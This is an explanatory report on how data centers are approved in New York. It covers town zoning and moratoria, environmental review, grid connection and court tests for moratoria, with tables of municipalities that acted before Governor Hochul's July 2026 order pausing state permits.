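# New York's Town Data Center Moratoria and the Statewide Order of July 2026

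## Who decides whether a data center is built in New York

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need to run. In 2025 and 2026, a number of New York towns and villages considered or passed moratoria on new data centers, which temporarily halt approvals while officials study the development or write rules for it. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts (MW) or more. No single office in New York decides whether a data center is built, so the towns and the governor were stopping different approvals.

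### What a large data center draws

The industry measures a data center's size by the most power it can draw at once, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. The law firm Cuddy & Feder, in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026), says a typical 50 MW facility occupies 150,000 square feet or more. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in Albany, counts a data center as hyperscale if it has at least 5,000 servers, and notes that developers propose this type more often as demand for artificial intelligence (AI) grows. AI models run on dense racks of specialized chips, which use far more electricity than ordinary servers in the same floor space.

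Recent proposals in New York are for data centers much larger than 50 MW. Developers want to build 300 MW data centers in Lysander, near Syracuse, and in the Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, and a 635 MW one near Massena, on the Canadian border. The large electricity users that started up across the whole state over the past decade total about 500 MW, and most of them are cryptocurrency mines, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) from the Market Monitoring Unit of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid.

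Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. Each kilogram of water that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 300 MW of heat entirely this way would evaporate close to three million gallons a day at full load. A closed loop that recirculates coolant through fan-driven radiators needs little water, though usually more electricity. Because water use varies so much between sites, residents can't work out a project's water demand from its power demand alone.

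Hochul's order cited nearly 12 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW each) of data center requests in the interconnection queue in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had entered in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The queue is the list of projects seeking a grid connection from NYISO. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) reports that it grew from six large projects totaling 1,045 MW in 2022 to 51 totaling 12,670 MW on 1 May 2026.

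NYISO's count includes chip factories, hydrogen plants and other heavy users as well as data centers. The NYISO MMU also gives "over 8 GW" for 2025, but for all large users, so the order's figures probably include some projects that are not data centers. Many of the projects may never open. NYISO's forecasters expect at most about 2,880 MW of the queue to be running by 2040, and on 1 May only one of the 51 projects was under construction.

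### The town: zoning, site plan and appeals

A developer might want to build a 300 MW data center, with half a million square feet of floor space, on 120 acres in a small upstate town. It would first have to find out whether the town's zoning allows one.

Towns control zoning under home rule, the power of New York's local governments to legislate on their own affairs unless state law forbids it. The elected town board exercises that power mainly by passing local laws. The state's Town Law, as published by FindLaw, lets the board regulate the "location and use of buildings, structures and land" for industry and other purposes. Town zoning does not apply inside incorporated villages or cities, which zone their own land. If the site's zoning district does not allow data centers, the developer needs the town board to change the rules. The New York State Senate's *Adoption of zoning regulations*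 (2014) requires the board to hold a public hearing before a change can take effect. The board can also tighten the rules, or adopt a moratorium while it decides what they should be.

If the zoning allows a data center, the decision usually moves to the planning board, an appointed body that reviews individual projects. The town board may authorize it to conduct site plan review, which covers the layout of a single parcel, including access roads, parking, screening, landscaping, and the size and position of buildings. The New York State Senate's *Site plan review* (2014) sets out the procedure. The planning board can approve the plan, approve it with modifications or reject it, and it can attach reasonable conditions that relate directly to the plan. If the town requires a hearing, the board has 62 days from receiving the application to hold one and another 62 days to decide, unless the developer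 agrees to an extension. It must also notify the county or regional planning agency when state law requires a referral. Anyone aggrieved by the decision has 30 days to challenge it in court.

Many zoning codes also require a special use permit, which FindLaw defines as authorization for a use the code already permits, provided the project meets requirements meant to protect the neighborhood. The town board can decide on these permits itself or delegate the decision, most often to the planning board. A planning board applies the standards already in the code and cannot change them, so residents who oppose a data center of any design have to persuade the town board.

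The zoning board of appeals has a narrower job, which is mainly to hear appeals from the decisions of the town's zoning officer, according to the New York Department of State's guide for local officials, *Zoning Board of Appeals* (2005). The town board appoints its members, who cannot also sit on the town board. Some appeals are about what the zoning code means. If a town's code never mentions data centers, a ruling on whether one counts as a warehouse or as light industry could decide whether it gets built.

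The appeals board also grants variances. As defined in the New York State Senate's *Zoning board of appeals* (2014), an area variance relaxes a physical limit, such as a maximum height, while a use variance allows a use that the zoning prohibits. Use variances are hard to get because the applicant has to show, among other things, that the land cannot earn a reasonable return under the existing zoning and that the applicant did not create the hardship. A developer that knowingly bought farmland for a data center would have trouble meeting the second requirement.

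### Environmental review

Each of these boards must comply with the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) before it can approve the project. The act requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they carry it out, fund it or approve it, but it doesn't create a separate permit. The state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) writes the detailed rules, which are now in its *State Environmental Quality Review* (2026).

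SEQRA applies to discretionary decisions, in which officials use judgment to grant, refuse or condition a permit. A ministerial act, such as issuing a fishing license, follows from fixed criteria and needs no review. The rules treat a building permit the same way when it depends only on compliance with the building code. They also exempt some other acts, including the adoption of a moratorium on development and a town board's refusal to consider a rezoning request.

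The rules presume that Type I actions, at the other end of the scale, are likely to have a significant effect. The imaginary project qualifies as Type I on two grounds. It would disturb more than 10 acres, and it would exceed 100,000 square feet, the limit for a facility in a town of 150,000 people or fewer. If it relied on evaporative cooling, it might also qualify by using more than two million gallons of water a day.

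The agencies that must make a decision then have 30 days to agree on a lead agency, which runs the review for all of them. The candidates would include the town board, the planning board and DEC. If they cannot agree, any of them or the developer can ask the DEC commissioner to choose. The commissioner first considers whether the expected effects are mainly local, regional or statewide. If they are mainly local, a local agency leads, all else being equal. A data center does not fit clearly into one category, because its fans and generators make noise for neighbors and its electricity use adds to the load on the statewide grid.

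The lead agency decides whether the project may have at least one significant adverse impact. The criteria include noise, water supply, conflict with the community's adopted plans and a major change in the amount of energy used. Since 12 June 2026 they have also included any disproportionate pollution burden on a disadvantaged community, according to the New York Planning Federation's *Adopted SEQR Amendments to Take Effect on June 12, 2026* (2026). A 300 MW project seems very likely to meet at least one of these criteria.

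A finding of possible harm triggers an environmental impact statement. The lead agency sets the statement's scope after hearing from the public, and the developer usually writes the draft. The public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft before the lead agency issues the final version. Each agency with a decision to make writes its own findings and can impose conditions related to the impacts identified in the statement. Leading the review gives an agency no new powers, so a planning board still cannot issue an air permit and DEC still cannot rezone farmland.

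An agency can also study the effects shared by a whole class of projects in a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), which can set thresholds and conditions for later projects. A project that stays within them may need little further study, but one with significant effects that the GEIS did not cover needs its own supplement. Hochul's order requires the Department of Public Service, the staff agency for utility regulation, to produce a GEIS on data centers.

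### State environmental permits

DEC issues permits for specific ways a data center may affect air and water, not for the facility itself. The permits required depend on the data center's design.

Separate permit programs cover water withdrawals and discharges. New York State requires a permit for any water withdrawal system whose capacity reaches the threshold of 100,000 gallons a day set by *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 601.2*. An evaporative system on the scale worked out above would use nearly thirty times that amount, so it would need a permit if it drew from its own wells or a lake. If the developer buys from a public water system, the supplier is responsible for the withdrawal and its permit. Discharging used cooling water into a stream or lake requires a separate permit.

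The air permits are mostly for backup generators, which run on diesel or gas when the grid fails. A large enough set of them may need a permit, according to *Powering the Next Generation of Data Centers* by the environmental consultancy Trinity Consultants. The Massena proposal includes 316 diesel generators. At the same ratio of generators to megawatts, the imaginary project would have about 150.

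Hochul's order applies to these DEC permits but not to local approvals, according to both DLA Piper and Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026). The developer could therefore keep pursuing its zoning change and site plan while its DEC application was on hold.

### The grid connection

Large users must enter NYISO's queue if they need more than 10 MW from the main transmission system or more than 80 MW from local lines, so a 300 MW project has to enter either way. NYISO then studies how the project would affect the reliability of the main grid. It has reason to look closely because it puts the state's baseline summer margin, the spare capacity left after expected demand, at only 417 MW for 2026.

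NYISO cannot use the study to veto a project. It says it assesses the impact of such projects but does not approve or site them. Once its operating committee has accepted the study, the developer and the local utility negotiate an agreement on the upgrades and who pays for them. The NYISO MMU calls NYISO's part in the process "largely informational" and criticizes the process for having no formal procedure to warn state and local authorities that a new project would undermine reliability. A town board can therefore rezone land for a data center without being officially told whether the grid can supply it.

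The process can still delay a developer. In early June 2026 the Tonawanda application was on hold, reportedly because of a backlog at NYISO. The rules may also change. *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026) reported that the state Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, opened a proceeding in February 2026 on how large users connect to the grid and who bears the cost.

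### Tax breaks

The developer will probably also want tax breaks from an industrial development agency, a public corporation that often serves a single county. These agencies can exempt a project from sales tax on building materials and equipment, mortgage recording tax, and much of its property tax. The owner makes negotiated payments in place of the exempted property tax. The sales tax exemption is worth a lot to a data center because servers are expensive and wear out or become obsolete within years.

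An industrial development agency cannot authorize or forbid construction, but its refusal to give financial aid can make a project unprofitable. SEQRA's definition of funding covers indirect financial assistance, so the agency must also wait for the environmental review before granting it.

### Timeline to the order

- 2024: The Town of Dryden, in Tompkins County, adopts its local law on data centers.
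- 2025: More than 8 GW of requests from large electricity users enter NYISO's queue.
- 12 February 2026: Hochul announces the Public Service Commission's proceeding on large users.
- 7 May 2026: Lysander's town board votes unanimously for a six-month moratorium, with more than 350 residents at the meeting, according to the Rockefeller Institute.
- 1 June 2026: St. Lawrence County, where Massena lies, urges its municipalities to consider moratoria.
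- 4 June 2026: The legislature passes the Responsible Data Center Development Act, with a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, as the law firm Davis Polk recounts in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: DEC's amended SEQRA rules take effect.
- 14 July 2026: Hochul signs Executive Order 62.

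## How a town adopts a moratorium and when courts uphold it

Without a moratorium, a developer who hears that stricter zoning is coming can rush to get permits under the old code. New York's zoning statutes don't mention moratoria, according to the New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), a guide for local officials. Towns rely instead on their general zoning powers and on decades of court decisions that allow them to impose moratoria.

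The guide distinguishes two kinds of moratorium. A land use moratorium keeps things as they are while a municipality revises its comprehensive plan or zoning. A police-power moratorium responds to an immediate danger, such as overflowing sewers, under a government's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. A town that relies on the police power has to prove an emergency in court.

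### From draft to expiry

York, a rural town in Livingston County in western New York, completed the whole procedure for adopting a data center moratorium in the summer of 2026.

A town first drafts the moratorium. The Department of State advises towns to use a local law, which it considers the strongest form of municipal enactment, and to treat it as an amendment to the zoning code. The text should define the activity it stops, describe the planning problem, set an end date and give landowners a way to seek relief.

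If the moratorium overrides part of the state's Town Law, it must name the section. This matters most for subdivisions, because a developer can claim automatic approval under section 276 if the planning board misses its deadline. In 1987 the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, struck down a moratorium in Stony Point because the town had not properly overridden that rule.

The board then introduces the proposal and schedules a public hearing. York's board did both on 9 June 2026, each by a 5–0 vote, according to the minutes, the Town of York's *York Town Board Meeting* (2026). The town must advertise the hearing in a newspaper and post a public notice. Courts enforce these requirements strictly. In 1966 a trial judge accepted that cities could adopt moratoria but struck down Utica's because the city had not given proper notice.

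Section 239-m of the General Municipal Law also requires a town to refer a zoning law to the county planning agency if the law affects land within 500 feet of certain features, including a municipal boundary, a state or county road, or a farm operation in an agricultural district. A town-wide moratorium will therefore almost always require referral.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 239-M*, the county has 30 days to respond, after which the town can act without its report. If the county recommends changes or disapproval, the town board can overrule it only by a majority plus one of all its members, which is four votes on a five-member board. Livingston County's planning board recommended approval of York's law on 9 July.

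A court can strike down even a modest moratorium if the town skips the county referral. In October 1996 the Town of Oyster Bay, on Long Island, halted building permits for new homes in one neighborhood for six months. Residents had petitioned the town after a builder, Joseph Caruso, planned to put two houses on a lot of about half an acre. The county did not review the law until December, six weeks after its adoption. In *Caruso v. Town of Oyster Bay* (available on FindLaw), the judge called the missing referral a jurisdictional defect and declared the moratorium invalid.

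SEQRA review takes little time at this stage because the law exempts moratoria, and York's board cited that exemption in its resolution. The exemption does not cover permanent zoning that may follow. Town officials told York residents that a permanent ban would need an environmental assessment and county input.

York held its hearing on 14 July, the day Hochul signed the state order. The board voted 4–0 for the law that evening, with one member absent, according to the minutes in the Town of York's *York Town Board Meeting* (2026). Members had had the draft since 9 June.

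A town must also file its local law with the Secretary of State. The Town of York's *Local Law Filing* (2026) bears a state stamp dated 24 July. The law took effect on filing, so its twelve-month moratorium runs to 24 July 2027.

The board can extend the moratorium twice, by up to six months each time. Each extension requires another local law, with notice and a hearing, and a finding that the study is still under way and needs more time. The two-year limit that officials described to residents as the legal maximum comes from York's own text. The courts have not set a fixed maximum. The board can also end the moratorium early by resolution once it has adopted new zoning. If the board neither extends the moratorium nor adopts new zoning, the moratorium lapses and developers can apply under the old code.

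### What York's law stops

The stated purpose of the Town of York's *Local Law No. 3 of 2026* (2026) is to give the town time to study data centers and consider zoning changes. The board found that data centers might affect the electricity supply, water, noise, traffic and the character of the town, and that its existing plan and regulations might not deal adequately with them. The law cites the town's zoning powers as its authority and does not claim an emergency. Its terms match those of the Town of York's *Proposed Local Law No. 3 of 2026* (2026).

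The law defines a data center as a facility used mainly to house and operate computer servers and related equipment. It sets no minimum size in megawatts or square feet. The definition covers AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, whether the owner is a private company or an institution. It excludes a "minor server room" that serves only the main business on the same site and has neither its own backup generator nor unusually large cooling equipment.

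For twelve months no town board or official may accept, process or approve an application for a data center anywhere in York. The halt covers special permits, site plans, subdivisions, building permits and certificates of occupancy. It also freezes any earlier application that still lacks a final discretionary approval. Existing data centers can carry out ordinary repairs if they do not expand, draw more power or add generators. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1,000 or 15 days in jail, and each day counts as a separate offense.

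York had no applications for a moratorium to pause. At the Town of York's *Public Hearing* (2026), a resident asked whether any company had approached the town or inquired, and was told no.

A landowner can still apply to the zoning board of appeals for a use variance. The law bars officials from accepting applications for zoning variances, except use variances based on unnecessary hardship. Officials said at the hearing that the owner would have to show that a data center was the only practical economic use of the land.

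The text protects the right to apply for a use variance, but does not state that an applicant who receives one could then get site plan approval or a building permit before the moratorium ends. The board presumably meant to allow this, because it cited the variance as part of the balance between the town's interests and those of property owners.

York's law is more clearly weak on subdivisions. It halts subdivision approvals, but it expressly overrides only the town's own laws and does not name section 276 of the Town Law. A developer whose project required a subdivision could argue, as the developer in Stony Point did, that the planning board's deadline was still running.

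### The courts' test

Drawing on past cases, the Department of State lists five requirements for a land use moratorium. It must have a valid public purpose, last a reasonable time for the work involved and have a definite end date. The town must strictly follow the adoption procedure, and the public at large must share the burden, rather than a few landowners. Courts also expect the town to be working on the plan or rules that justified the moratorium.

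Courts apply a stricter test to police-power moratoria, which comes from a dispute over a nursing home in New York City. The Belle Harbor Realty Corporation applied in early 1972 to build a four-story home, and city departments approved its plans between July and September. Neighbors who thought the sewers were inadequate sued to stop the permit, but the city got their case dismissed. After more complaints about sewer backups, the city inspected the pipes and found that they dated from 1889, were too narrow and had to be cleared of sand repeatedly. The city then revoked its approvals, and the developer sued, arguing that officials had given in to community pressure.

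In *Belle Harbor Realty Corp. v. Kerr*, Wachtler (1974) wrote for the Court of Appeals that a municipality cannot use its police power solely as a pretext to calm community opposition. It must show that it acted out of "dire necessity", that its action is reasonably calculated to relieve or prevent the crisis, and that it is taking steps to fix the problem.

The Department of State's guide describes the decision as upholding the revocation, which slightly overstates the ruling. The court dismissed the petition but gave the developer 30 days to start a new case on whether the sewer danger was real or a pretext. Although the case concerned a single building rather than a moratorium, later judges applied its test to moratoria.

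One of those cases was about fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing underground rock. In December 2011 Binghamton's city council banned gas drilling and related activities until the end of 2013. The city said it was using its police power, and it did not refer the law to the county. According to Innovation Trail's *Binghamton mayor considering options on fracking* (2012), the mayor said the council had skipped the zoning process partly because some members were about to leave office. More than 100 other upstate towns had passed anti-drilling laws through the zoning process.

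Lebous (2012) struck the law down in *Jeffrey v Ryan*. The city argued that the law was not a moratorium, but the judge noted that it was temporary and that its drafters had called it a "de facto moratorium". He then applied the *Belle Harbor* test, and the law failed every part. The city had offered conclusions about the dangers of drilling but no evidence. There was no crisis, because the state was not yet issuing the permits that drillers needed. The city was not studying the problem, and it could not explain why such a serious threat would disappear when the law expired.

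*Home Rule Update*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), interprets the ruling as covering only certain moratoria adopted under the police power. On that reading, the ruling poses little threat to York's moratorium, because the town board used its zoning powers, referred the law to the county and committed itself to a study. The judge in the Oyster Bay case also treated the emergency test as one for police-power laws.

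A recent appeals ruling makes the distinction less secure. In *Matter of Stewart Hill, LLC v Town of New Windsor* (2026), the Appellate Division, Second Department, considered a town's moratorium on development approvals. The court first quoted the zoning test, under which a moratorium is valid if it is reasonably designed to halt development while the town considers new zoning. It then quoted the rule that interference with property under the police power must respond to "a genuine crisis or emergency", and found that New Windsor had failed to meet "the foregoing standards". The court specifically objected to an irrational exception in the town's law, so the decision does not settle whether every zoning moratorium must respond to a crisis. Developers can still cite it to argue that every moratorium must.

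York would have trouble proving a crisis when no developer had approached it. A developer could also use the argument about permits from the Binghamton case, because the governor's order has paused state permits for the largest data centers. But York's law also covers much smaller facilities, and preparing for a new kind of land use is one of the ordinary reasons the Department of State gives for a moratorium. A court that applied the zoning test would probably uphold York's law.

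### How long is too long

Courts consider both how long a moratorium lasted and what the town did during that time. The table gives examples from the New York Department of State's guide and its training slides, *Land Use Moratoria* (2024).

| Municipality and year of ruling | Reason for the halt | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner, 1974 | New zoning code | About four years, through annual renewals | Struck down |
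| Stanford, 1985 | Master plan and zoning | More than five years | Struck down |
| Huntington, 1991 | Waterfront plan affecting docks | Almost three years, after two extensions | Struck down |
| Pine Plains, 1991 | New zoning code | Five years | Struck down |
| Harrison, 1995 | Rules for cell phone antennas | 90 days | Upheld |
| Rockville Centre, 2002 | Zoning for big-box stores | One year | Upheld |
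| Italy, 2006 | Rules for wind farms | More than two years | Upheld, with 90 more days to finish |

Gardiner lost because it had made little meaningful progress until shortly before the case. Stanford lost even though it had adopted a master plan and drafted a zoning code. The Town of Italy wind case is the most useful precedent for data centers because the court gave the town more time to deal with a technical subject.

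The Department of State says it is unclear whether a moratorium of more than a year is reasonable, and that the answer may depend on the subject. York's initial term is within the range courts have accepted. A second extension would need a good explanation, especially since towns can now start from existing research. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) compiles policies from 17 existing guides on subjects such as noise, water, backup generators and the cost of removing an abandoned site.

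### Pending applications and vested rights

Filing an application does not protect a developer from a moratorium. Under the Court of Appeals' general rule for zoning changes, an owner has a vested right to finish a project under the old rules only after both substantial construction and substantial spending, completed before the new law takes effect. A town cannot use a moratorium to stop a project if the owner began work under a valid building permit and met this test in good faith.

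Spending money on equipment is not enough to give a landowner a vested right. In the Town of Ellenburg, a landowner spent more than $850,000 on a waste incinerator project while a moratorium was in force, including the purchase of the incinerator, which the owner put in storage. The court found no vested right because the owner had not built anything substantial on the land and had not shown that it couldn't recover the money, presumably by selling the machine. A data center developer that had ordered servers and transformers but not started building would probably fail for the same reasons.

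York's law took effect 45 days after the board introduced it. The law would almost certainly have frozen any application a developer rushed to file in those weeks, because the developer would have had too little time to get approvals and build anything substantial.

A town can still lose in court over a pending application if it treats similar projects differently. The New Windsor case began with a 2017 application for a business park on 120 acres. In November 2019 the planning board found that the project would not significantly harm the environment. Three months later the town adopted a moratorium that exempted subdivision applications with such a finding but not site plan applications. The appeals court found no rational basis for the difference and confirmed that the business park was exempt. York avoided that problem by freezing every kind of application that still lacked a final approval.

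### How a developer sues

A developer can challenge a moratorium in two main ways. An Article 78 proceeding, the standard way to contest the actions of local officials in New York, must begin within four months. It is the proper way to challenge how a town adopted a law, including a failure to refer it to the county. An action for a declaratory judgment asks the court to decide whether the law itself is valid and generally must begin within six years. Developers often bring both. In the Binghamton case, the Article 78 claim came too late, but the request for a declaratory judgment succeeded.

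The four-month period for York had ended by late November 2026, whether a court counted from the vote or the filing. A developer who arrived later could still challenge the law's substance.

The developer also needs standing, which in land use cases means a real harm different from the general public's. The Binghamton judge found that a company with 11 acres of heavy industrial land had standing because the law took away its chance to apply for a drilling permit. He did not need to decide whether the other challengers, including a hotel that had gained business from drilling in Pennsylvania, had standing. In York, a company that owned or had an option on a suitable site would have a much stronger claim to standing than one that was only looking at the area.

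Some developers may also claim that a moratorium has taken their property without compensation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002, in a case about a 32-month halt around Lake Tahoe, that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking. Courts must consider the circumstances and the value of the whole property. The landowner must also try administrative remedies first, which in York would probably mean applying for a use variance.

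The *Belle Harbor* test may not help in federal court. The federal judge in the Italy wind case wrote that it might be New York's law but was not the test for a federal due process claim, as quoted in vLex's entry for *Belle Harbor Realty Corp. v. Kerr* (1974).

A developer who wins in court may still be unable to build. The judge who struck down Oyster Bay's moratorium refused to order a building permit for Caruso and sent the application back for ordinary processing. By contrast, Newsday reported that a judge ordered Shelter Island to issue a permit for an 11,000-square-foot house, which the owners had applied for in 2020, despite the town's six-month moratorium on very large homes. Appeals can also leave a win unsettled for years. The New Windsor developer won in the trial court in 2021, but the town appealed, and the appeals court did not rule until March 2026, six years after the town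 adopted the moratorium.

### Are these laws bans in disguise?

The law firm Cuddy & Feder argued shortly before the governor's order that most local moratoria on data centers are reactions to public pressure, meant to exclude a new technology rather than plan for it. It counted at least 20 active moratoria in the state, some lasting three years, and said few municipalities were doing the planning that would justify them. It also complained that many of the laws cover small data centers of a type that has existed for decades. The firm advocates for data centers, which it calls critical infrastructure, and it names no municipality as an example.

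The minutes of two town hearings contain some evidence of public pressure that a developer's lawyer would quote. East Fishkill's supervisor opened a hearing in June 2026 by describing several weeks of residents' concerns about a possible data center, according to the minutes of the Town of East Fishkill (2026). York's minutes record a consensus among those at its hearing that the town could not support a data center of any size.

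Public opposition does not invalidate a moratorium if the town also has a genuine planning purpose. Residents often bring gaps in the zoning code to a board's attention. But a court may strike down a moratorium if opposition is the town's only justification. In 1995 an appeals court struck down a moratorium on cell phone towers in Tarrytown because officials were responding to public opposition and unsubstantiated health fears rather than a planning need. The Department of State also warns towns not to delay a project in the hope that the developer will go away.

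York can reasonably answer the charge that towns do no planning, because on the night it adopted the moratorium, its board committed up to $25,000 toward a $100,000 rewrite of its zoning law. A state grant would cover the rest, though York might not get it. The grant application does not mention data centers, but the rewrite would be an obvious place for the new rules. When a resident suggested a ban instead, officials replied that they would need proof and could not rely on "town consensus". In Tompkins County, the Town of Lansing's *Local Law No. 7 of the Year 2025* (2025) also tied a proposed moratorium to a state-funded zoning rewrite.

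Some moratoria lead to bans. Dryden's ended in February 2026 with a permanent prohibition in the zoning code, according to 607 News Now's *Dryden Town Board bans data centers* (2026). That alone does not make the moratorium improper, because New York towns can ban some industries outright. In *In the Matter of Mark S. Wallach* (2014), Graffeo wrote for the Court of Appeals that towns could use zoning to prohibit oil and gas production, including fracking. Dryden was one of the two towns in that case. The ruling depended on whether state oil and gas law prevented such bans, so it doesn't guarantee that every data center ban would survive, but it makes it hard to argue that a town must allow every industry.

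A town that wants a ban can lawfully pursue one through a study, public hearings and a zoning amendment. Brookhaven's supervisor told residents who wanted an immediate ban that the town could not rule "by fiat" and would first have to spend the moratorium writing a code (Fire Island News, *Brookhaven approves 18 month data center moratorium after marathon hearing*).

Cuddy & Feder's criticism is strongest on length. Courts have rejected moratoria of about three years or longer, and a town that sets a three-year term at the outset would have to explain why it needs that long to write rules for one type of building. York's twelve-month moratorium is much easier to defend.

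The firm also has a point about small facilities. York's law would stop a 1 MW data center as well as a 300 MW one, and it could cover a company's own server room if the room had a dedicated backup generator. A town can reasonably argue that it needs to study a use before deciding which sizes are harmless, but it could exempt small facilities in the meantime at little risk.

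## Which municipalities acted before 14 July 2026

When Hochul signed the order, at least 15 New York municipalities had a moratorium or permanent ban on data centers in place. At least 12 others had taken some step toward a moratorium, though one of them had since dropped the idea. Most of these actions date from May 2026 or later.

### Adopted measures

Nine of the 15 appear in an update on data center policy that the Rockefeller Institute (2026) published in the summer. A June presentation by the Onondaga County Planning Board (2026) adds five towns around Syracuse: DeWitt, Manlius, Salina, Skaneateles and Van Buren. The last is Clifton Park, north of Albany, whose board voted on 7 July, according to the Town of Clifton Park's *Notice of Adoption Local Law No. 9 of 2026* (2026).

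All the municipalities in the table are towns except North Tonawanda. A dash means the detail is unknown, and the table gives a size limit only where one is known.

| Municipality (county) | Measure and date | Length and size limit | Project behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of North Tonawanda (Niagara) | Moratorium, 16 July 2024; extended 16 June 2026 | Two years, plus one | For the extension, a plan to turn a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data center |
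| Dryden (Tompkins) | Moratorium, 31 July 2024; ban, 19 February 2026 | 18 months, then permanent | New York Metro Cloud proposal |
| Oneonta (Otsego) | Moratorium, May 2026 | One year; draft exempted some low-power uses | Eco-Yotta proposal on farmland |
| Lysander (Onondaga) | Moratorium, 7 May 2026 | Six months | Ranalli data center, 300 MW |
| Perth (Fulton) | Moratorium, 4 June, probably 2026 | One year | None reported |
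| Allegany (Cattaraugus) | Ban, June 2026 | Permanent | None |
| Bethlehem (Albany) | Moratorium, 24 June 2026 | One year | — |
| East Fishkill (Dutchess) | Moratorium, 25 June 2026 | Three years | Treetop inquiry, 1,000 MW |
| Clay (Onondaga) | Moratorium, late June 2026 | One year | None |
| Clifton Park (Saratoga) | Moratorium, 7 July 2026 | One year | — |
| Manlius (Onondaga) | Moratorium, by 9 July 2026 | One year | — |
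| DeWitt, Salina and Van Buren (Onondaga) | Moratoria, by June 2026 | — | — |
| Skaneateles (Onondaga) | Ban, by June 2026 | Permanent | — |

The evidence that a moratorium was enacted is weakest for DeWitt, Salina and Van Buren. The county's list labels only Clay's moratorium as proposed, which implies that the others were already law. The Onondaga County Planning Board's *Actions on GML Section 239 Referrals* (2026) also shows that the three town boards had referrals before the county on 3 June, which were probably the moratoria. The evidence is stronger for Manlius, because BTW Media's *New York town approves 12-month data centre moratorium* reported a unanimous vote there.

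North Tonawanda passed the earliest moratorium in the table, *Local Law 2024-2 to Adopt a Two-Year Moratorium on Cryptocurrency Mining* (City of North Tonawanda, 2024). The law also covers "data processing centers", and its findings mention the electricity demand of AI. The council approved a one-year extension on 16 June 2026 (City of North Tonawanda, 2026), although the Rockefeller Institute dates it to 15 June. A plant manager had presented the conversion plan to the city's planning commission a week earlier, according to WKBW's *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*.

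### Perth's date

A June 2026 Rockefeller Institute post dated Perth's one-year moratorium to 4 June 2025, but the year is probably a mistake for 2026. The post covered developments since the Institute's May 2026 policy brief, and it described Perth's vote between those of Lysander (7 May 2026) and St. Lawrence County (1 June 2026). A one-year moratorium adopted in June 2025 would also have been expiring when the Institute reported it as news. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New York* (2026), an advocacy sheet also from June, mentions the moratorium but gives no date.

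A copy of the town's local law would show which year is correct. If it is 2025, Perth was the only New York municipality known to have adopted a moratorium that year, and its moratorium lapsed before the governor's order unless the board extended it. The total would then fall from 15 to 14. Perth's supervisor, Greg Fagan, cited energy use and a wish to keep decisions local.

### Proposals and unconfirmed laws

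The next table lists measures that were still pending on 14 July, that a board had withdrawn, or whose outcome is uncertain.

Lewiston, Hamden, Winfield and Alexander may have adopted moratoria before 14 July 2026. The Town of Lewiston's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) announced a hearing on a moratorium covering data centers, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines. The online inventory *New York Moratoria* (2026) describes the proposal as covering the operation and expansion of facilities as well as new construction, and identifies no project behind it. It's unclear whether Lewiston's board ever adopted the law. The published texts of Hamden's moratorium, Winfield's *Local Law No. 2 of 2026 Data Center Moratorium* (2026) and Alexander's *Adopting Local Law 2 of 2026 Imposing a Nine Month Moratorium* (2026) read as finished laws, but the dates of any final votes are unknown. Alexander's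 text still had a blank for the resolution number.

| Town (county) | Position on 14 July 2026 | Length and size limit | Project behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lansing (Tompkins) | Withdrawn 19 November 2025 | One year; large developments of several kinds | Mainly TeraWulf data center, up to 400 MW |
| Lewiston (Niagara) | Uncertain; hearing set for 13 April 2026 | — | None identified |
| Hamden (Delaware) | Uncertain; text public by 20 May 2026 | One year; no known minimum | — |
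| Winfield (Herkimer) | Uncertain; text public in June 2026 | One year; 0.5 MW and above | — |
| Alexander (Genesee) | Uncertain; hearing held 23 June 2026 | Nine months | — |
| Enfield (Tompkins) | Pending; planning board told to draft rules on 13 May 2026 | — | — |
| Orangetown (Rockland) | Pending; proposed 9 June 2026 | — | Existing proposals exempt |
| York (Livingston) | Pending until that evening's vote; introduced 9 June 2026 | One year; no minimum | None |
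| Lockport (Niagara) | Pending; hearing set for 8 July 2026 | 18 months | None |
| East Greenbush (Rensselaer) | Pending; hearing set for 8 July 2026 | Six months | — |
| Brookhaven (Suffolk) | Pending; hearing set for July 2026 | 18 months | — |
| Cicero (Onondaga) | Pending; hearing set for 22 July 2026 | "Large-scale" data centers | — |

The Town of York's record of its 14 July hearing already describes the governor's order, so the board voted knowing about it.

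The pending measures were at different stages. The Town of East Greenbush (2026) had a complete text for residents to read before its hearing, while the Town of Enfield (2026) was still revising its draft in August. Orangetown had hired a consulting firm to help write its moratorium but had not set a hearing date, according to *Data Center Moratorium Proposed in Orangetown* (Garvey, 2026).

Three more municipalities had proposals around the date of the order. Islip's board had voted to hold an August hearing on an 18-month moratorium, Kmack (2026) reported on 14 July in *Islip considers an 18-month data center moratorium*. Cambria, in Niagara County, had a nine-month proposal before the county planning board by the following week, according to CNHI. Endicott, in Broome County, the only village among all these municipalities, had scheduled a vote for 20 July on a one-year halt to hyperscale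 data centers but then postponed the vote.

### Why published counts disagree

*New York Moratoria* listed five measures in April 2026 and found none in force. Lewiston, Lysander and Oneonta had proposals pending, Lansing had withdrawn its proposal, and Dryden had replaced its moratorium with a ban. The inventory missed North Tonawanda's active moratorium, so at least one was in force that month.

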